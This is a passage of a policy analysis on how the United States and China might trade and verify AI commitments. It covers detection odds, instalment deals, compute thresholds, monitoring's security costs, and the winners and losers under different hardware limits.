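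Finally, G can change after the two sides make the promise. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want AI to help them decide faster and act before their enemies. He worries that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure would come to rely on the machine's recommendations. In peacetime, letting software start an operation may be worth almost nothing, so even a 10% chance of discovery is enough to deter it. In a war over Taiwan, a few minutes' advantage might be worth a great deal, and the United States would have little trade left to withdraw as punishment. The promise is therefore weakest in war, the situation the two presidents made it for. Even full access to a command post might not settle whether a side had kept the promise, because logs can't show whether an officer thought about a decision before pressing the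 button.

### Ways to trade it anyway

Researchers who work on verification disagree with the strict view, which treats the chance of detection as fixed. Daley's example is the Group of Scientific Experts, which started long before governments agreed on a nuclear test ban and spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks an AI counterpart would need much shorter cycles, perhaps beginning with each country running its own exercises in parallel. Security agencies, AI companies, chipmakers and independent scientists would test what a proposed system can detect, what it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning. The exchange of testing practices could grow into something like this, although what Bessent described covers tests of models, not of monitoring equipment.

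New checks would help with some promises more than others. Devices attached to chips may one day give inspectors a good estimate of how much computing a company has done, but they would do little to enforce a promise not to train on American models' answers.

Governments can also exchange concessions in instalments, as the United States and China have done in their trade truce. The first truce, in May 2025, lasted 90 days. The two governments extended it by another 90 days in August and by a year in November. In September 2026 they extended it by two more months, to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In exchange for lower American tariffs and other relief, China has not reimposed the rare-earth export controls it suspended in October 2025. A separate suspension, with its own expiry date, covers gallium,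 germanium and antimony.

Neither side has to trust the other for longer than the current instalment. If Washington raised tariffs, Beijing could restore its controls within days, and an economist at the French bank Natixis thinks restoring them would destroy the truce, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The arrangement has so far survived serious quarrels. After the American rule on rented chips, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. On 30 November the American government warned companies about growing risks in China, and Beijing accused it of "malicious smearing". The two presidents still expected to meet in Miami in December, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*.

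Instalments work well here because each side notices at once if the other stops. They help less when nobody can see whether a promise is being kept. Suppose the United States divides its reward of 20 into ten yearly payments of 2, and China gains 1 a year from cheating on data. If American monitors have a 10% chance each year of catching a cheat, then by cheating in the first year China gains 1 and risks the nine remaining payments. Its expected loss is 0.1 × 18 = 1.8, so it keeps the promise. But if 10% is the chance of catching the cheat at any time in the ten years, the chance in each year is only about 1%. The expected loss is then about 0.2, so China still gains by cheating.

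Even with a fresh 10% chance every year, the promise weakens as the payments run out. Once only five payments are left to lose, the expected loss from breaking the promise is no more than the gain. The two sides would have to renew the deal well before it ends, as they have repeatedly done with the truce.

Vaynman argues that a state needs less transparency when a violation would have only a small effect on the balance of power, and much more when the violation would be something like a secret nuclear weapon. Violating the Soviet promises of 1991 on tactical nuclear weapons would have had only a small effect, and the same is true of the incident channel and the exchange of testing practices. If China keeps an accident secret or withholds a test, the United States will be about as safe as it was before September 2026.

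That is a good defense of these understandings, but it doesn't make them useful in a bargain. If a breach would hardly matter to Washington, Washington will not offer much in return for compliance. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, suggests that the two governments may start with something easy, such as farm trade, to build trust. Small promises about AI could also build trust, provided each side can see that the other is keeping them.

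### When less computing is enough

The strict view leaves hardware as the natural subject of a bargain, but a limit on hardware can stop restricting how capable models become even if both sides obey it. Suppose researchers cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third of its previous level every year, and an agreement signed in 2027 bans training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. By 2030 a company could stay just under the limit and train a model as capable as one that needed 27 times as much computing in 2027.

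To keep the same effect, the governments would have to lower the limit to about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP by 2030, which would be much harder to enforce. A cheat using 1,000 hidden H100s at 40% utilization would need nine and a half months to reach the original limit but only 11 days to reach the new one. The chance of detecting a broken hardware promise would therefore start high but fall each year towards the data promise's 10%, unless monitoring improved as quickly.

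Daley adds that companies can make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer before it answers. A limit on training runs does not cover this, but a limit on the total number of chips does, at least partly, because the extra computation needs more chips.

He still argues that training runs are the best thing to monitor for now. A large run needs chips, power and coordination, which produce evidence before the model is finished. He treats the amount of computing as a warning sign, not as a measure of what a model can do, and expects the parties would have to keep changing what they monitor.

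This makes his preferred bargain more modest than a ban. Each country would have to declare any training run above an agreed size in advance and let the other monitor it. Companies would keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed, and a joint office would compare them with lists of chips. Both countries could go on developing AI without taking each other by surprise. Such warning loses less value than a ceiling does as algorithms improve, though a rival could still get a surprising model out of a small, undeclared run.

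### More eyes, less room

Daley also argues, starting from Coe and Vaynman's tradeoff between transparency and security, that better monitoring can narrow the range of possible agreements. If a company reports only the total computing done on its chips each week, a rival with good AI analysis might still work out the timing of its experiments. Patterns of chip failures might show how reliable the country's computing base is. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and published research, even a narrow report could reveal when the next model is due. The company also has to consider that a rival can store the reports and analyse them years later with better software.

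Better AI analysis can end a deal even though it makes compliance easier to check. Suppose, on a made-up scale, that the United States needs at least 40 units of access to a Chinese data center to be sure of compliance, and China can safely allow up to 50. Both could accept any level from 40 to 50. Then AI improves the inspectors' analysis, so they need only 30 units to check compliance but can learn as many secrets from 25 as they used to learn from 50. China lowers its limit to 25, and no level is acceptable to both. If the American requirement had fallen to 20 instead, both could still accept any level from 20 to 25.

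Daley expects domestic politics to make things worse. When China restricts access, American inspectors are less certain, and opponents of the agreement in Washington can use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which make China more worried about spying. He draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which treats what counts as "adequate" monitoring as a political decision. In the debate over banning underground nuclear tests, opponents assumed the best conditions for hiding an explosion in a cavity, while supporters stressed how hard that would be. Both sides had technical arguments, but the science did not decide how much risk was acceptable.

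He proposes a remedy he calls filterability, in which inspectors use methods that separate information about compliance from everything else, and the inspected country can verify what the inspectors collected and kept. He also wants experts to test ways of cheating under agreed assumptions, with independent replication, so that opponents cannot start a new technical controversy whenever a deal comes close. He admits that these measures would only slow the cycle, and that nobody knows whether filtering would work against a hostile state.

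Vaynman's earlier article qualifies this argument. She expects better satellites to make agreements more likely, because they let a state see more without asking for new access that the other side might fear. The danger comes from tools that need the inspected state's consent, especially if that state can't confirm what they collect. She also expects agreements to become less likely as technology makes hiding easier, because the monitor then needs more access.

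Daley's cycle is plausible, but he cites no agreement that failed because monitoring had improved. The long delay before the nuclear test ban supports only his point about politics, because the better monitoring came mostly from distant stations that put no Soviet secrets at risk. For AI, his argument would apply far more to devices inside data centers than to overhead images of the buildings.

### Who would gain from a deal about hardware

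If the two governments limited only hardware, the effect would depend on the kind of limit.

| Kind of deal | Who would gain at first | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The same ceiling on chips for both | China | It has far fewer chips, so the ceiling would hold back mainly American companies |
| A freeze at current numbers | United States | It would keep its lead, and China could not turn its spare electricity into computing |
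| A ceiling on generating capacity | United States, but hardly in AI | China builds far more power stations, but AI uses little of their output |
| American chips for Chinese power equipment | Both | Each would get something it is short of, if Beijing let its companies buy the chips |

An equal ceiling of 3 million H100-equivalents would have let China keep all the computing power it could use at the end of 2025, which ChinaTalk estimates at 2.8 million. American companies would have had to switch chips off. A freeze would instead put the burden on China, which would give up the chance to catch up using Huawei's chips. Bessent said in November that China was probably many years behind in chips. If he is right, Washington has little reason to make concessions for a freeze, since it would stay ahead anyway.

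The United States, as the leader in AI, has been reluctant throughout the talks. In May Bessent said he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This fits a condition of Daley's proposal, which is that a government that expects a lasting advantage from its lead loses by giving warning, so it will join only if it doubts that the lead will last.

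Chips may also lose value as a concession. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) say that American restrictions only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency, and Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200. If Huawei's chips keep improving, Washington will get less in return for offering Nvidia's. China's electricity may hold its value for longer, because a shortage of power stations and transformers takes years to fix. That gives Washington a reason to bargain early and Beijing a reason to wait, although Chinese companies short of chips today might not want to wait.

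A deal on hardware would not cover the algorithms that make chips more productive, the engineers who invent them, training data, copied model outputs or models that companies keep to themselves. American companies would probably gain most from being free to develop unreleased models, since they have more chips for training. The freedom to copy probably helps Chinese companies most, because they have more to learn from American models than American companies have to learn from theirs. Both countries would put more effort into algorithms, and the one with fewer chips would have the stronger incentive. The SALT limits on launchers had a similar effect when they left the United States and the Soviet Union free to add warheads.

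A government can monitor little besides hardware from outside, but anyone can see when a Chinese company publishes a model's weights. Bessent worries about Chinese open models that are "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones and have no guardrails, so a Chinese promise to hold some of them back would be worth something to Washington. In return, Washington could offer chips, which Beijing can count.

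If the promise covered every model above a certain number of parameters, the United States would notice almost any breach. With p close to 1, L at 20 and G at 10, China would keep its word. But a model's size is a crude guide to its danger, and a limit based on test scores would bring back the disputes about tools and settings. The United States could not recall a model once people had downloaded it, so the threat of losing future chips would have to deter China before publication. Like any limit on published weights, the promise would bind mainly China.
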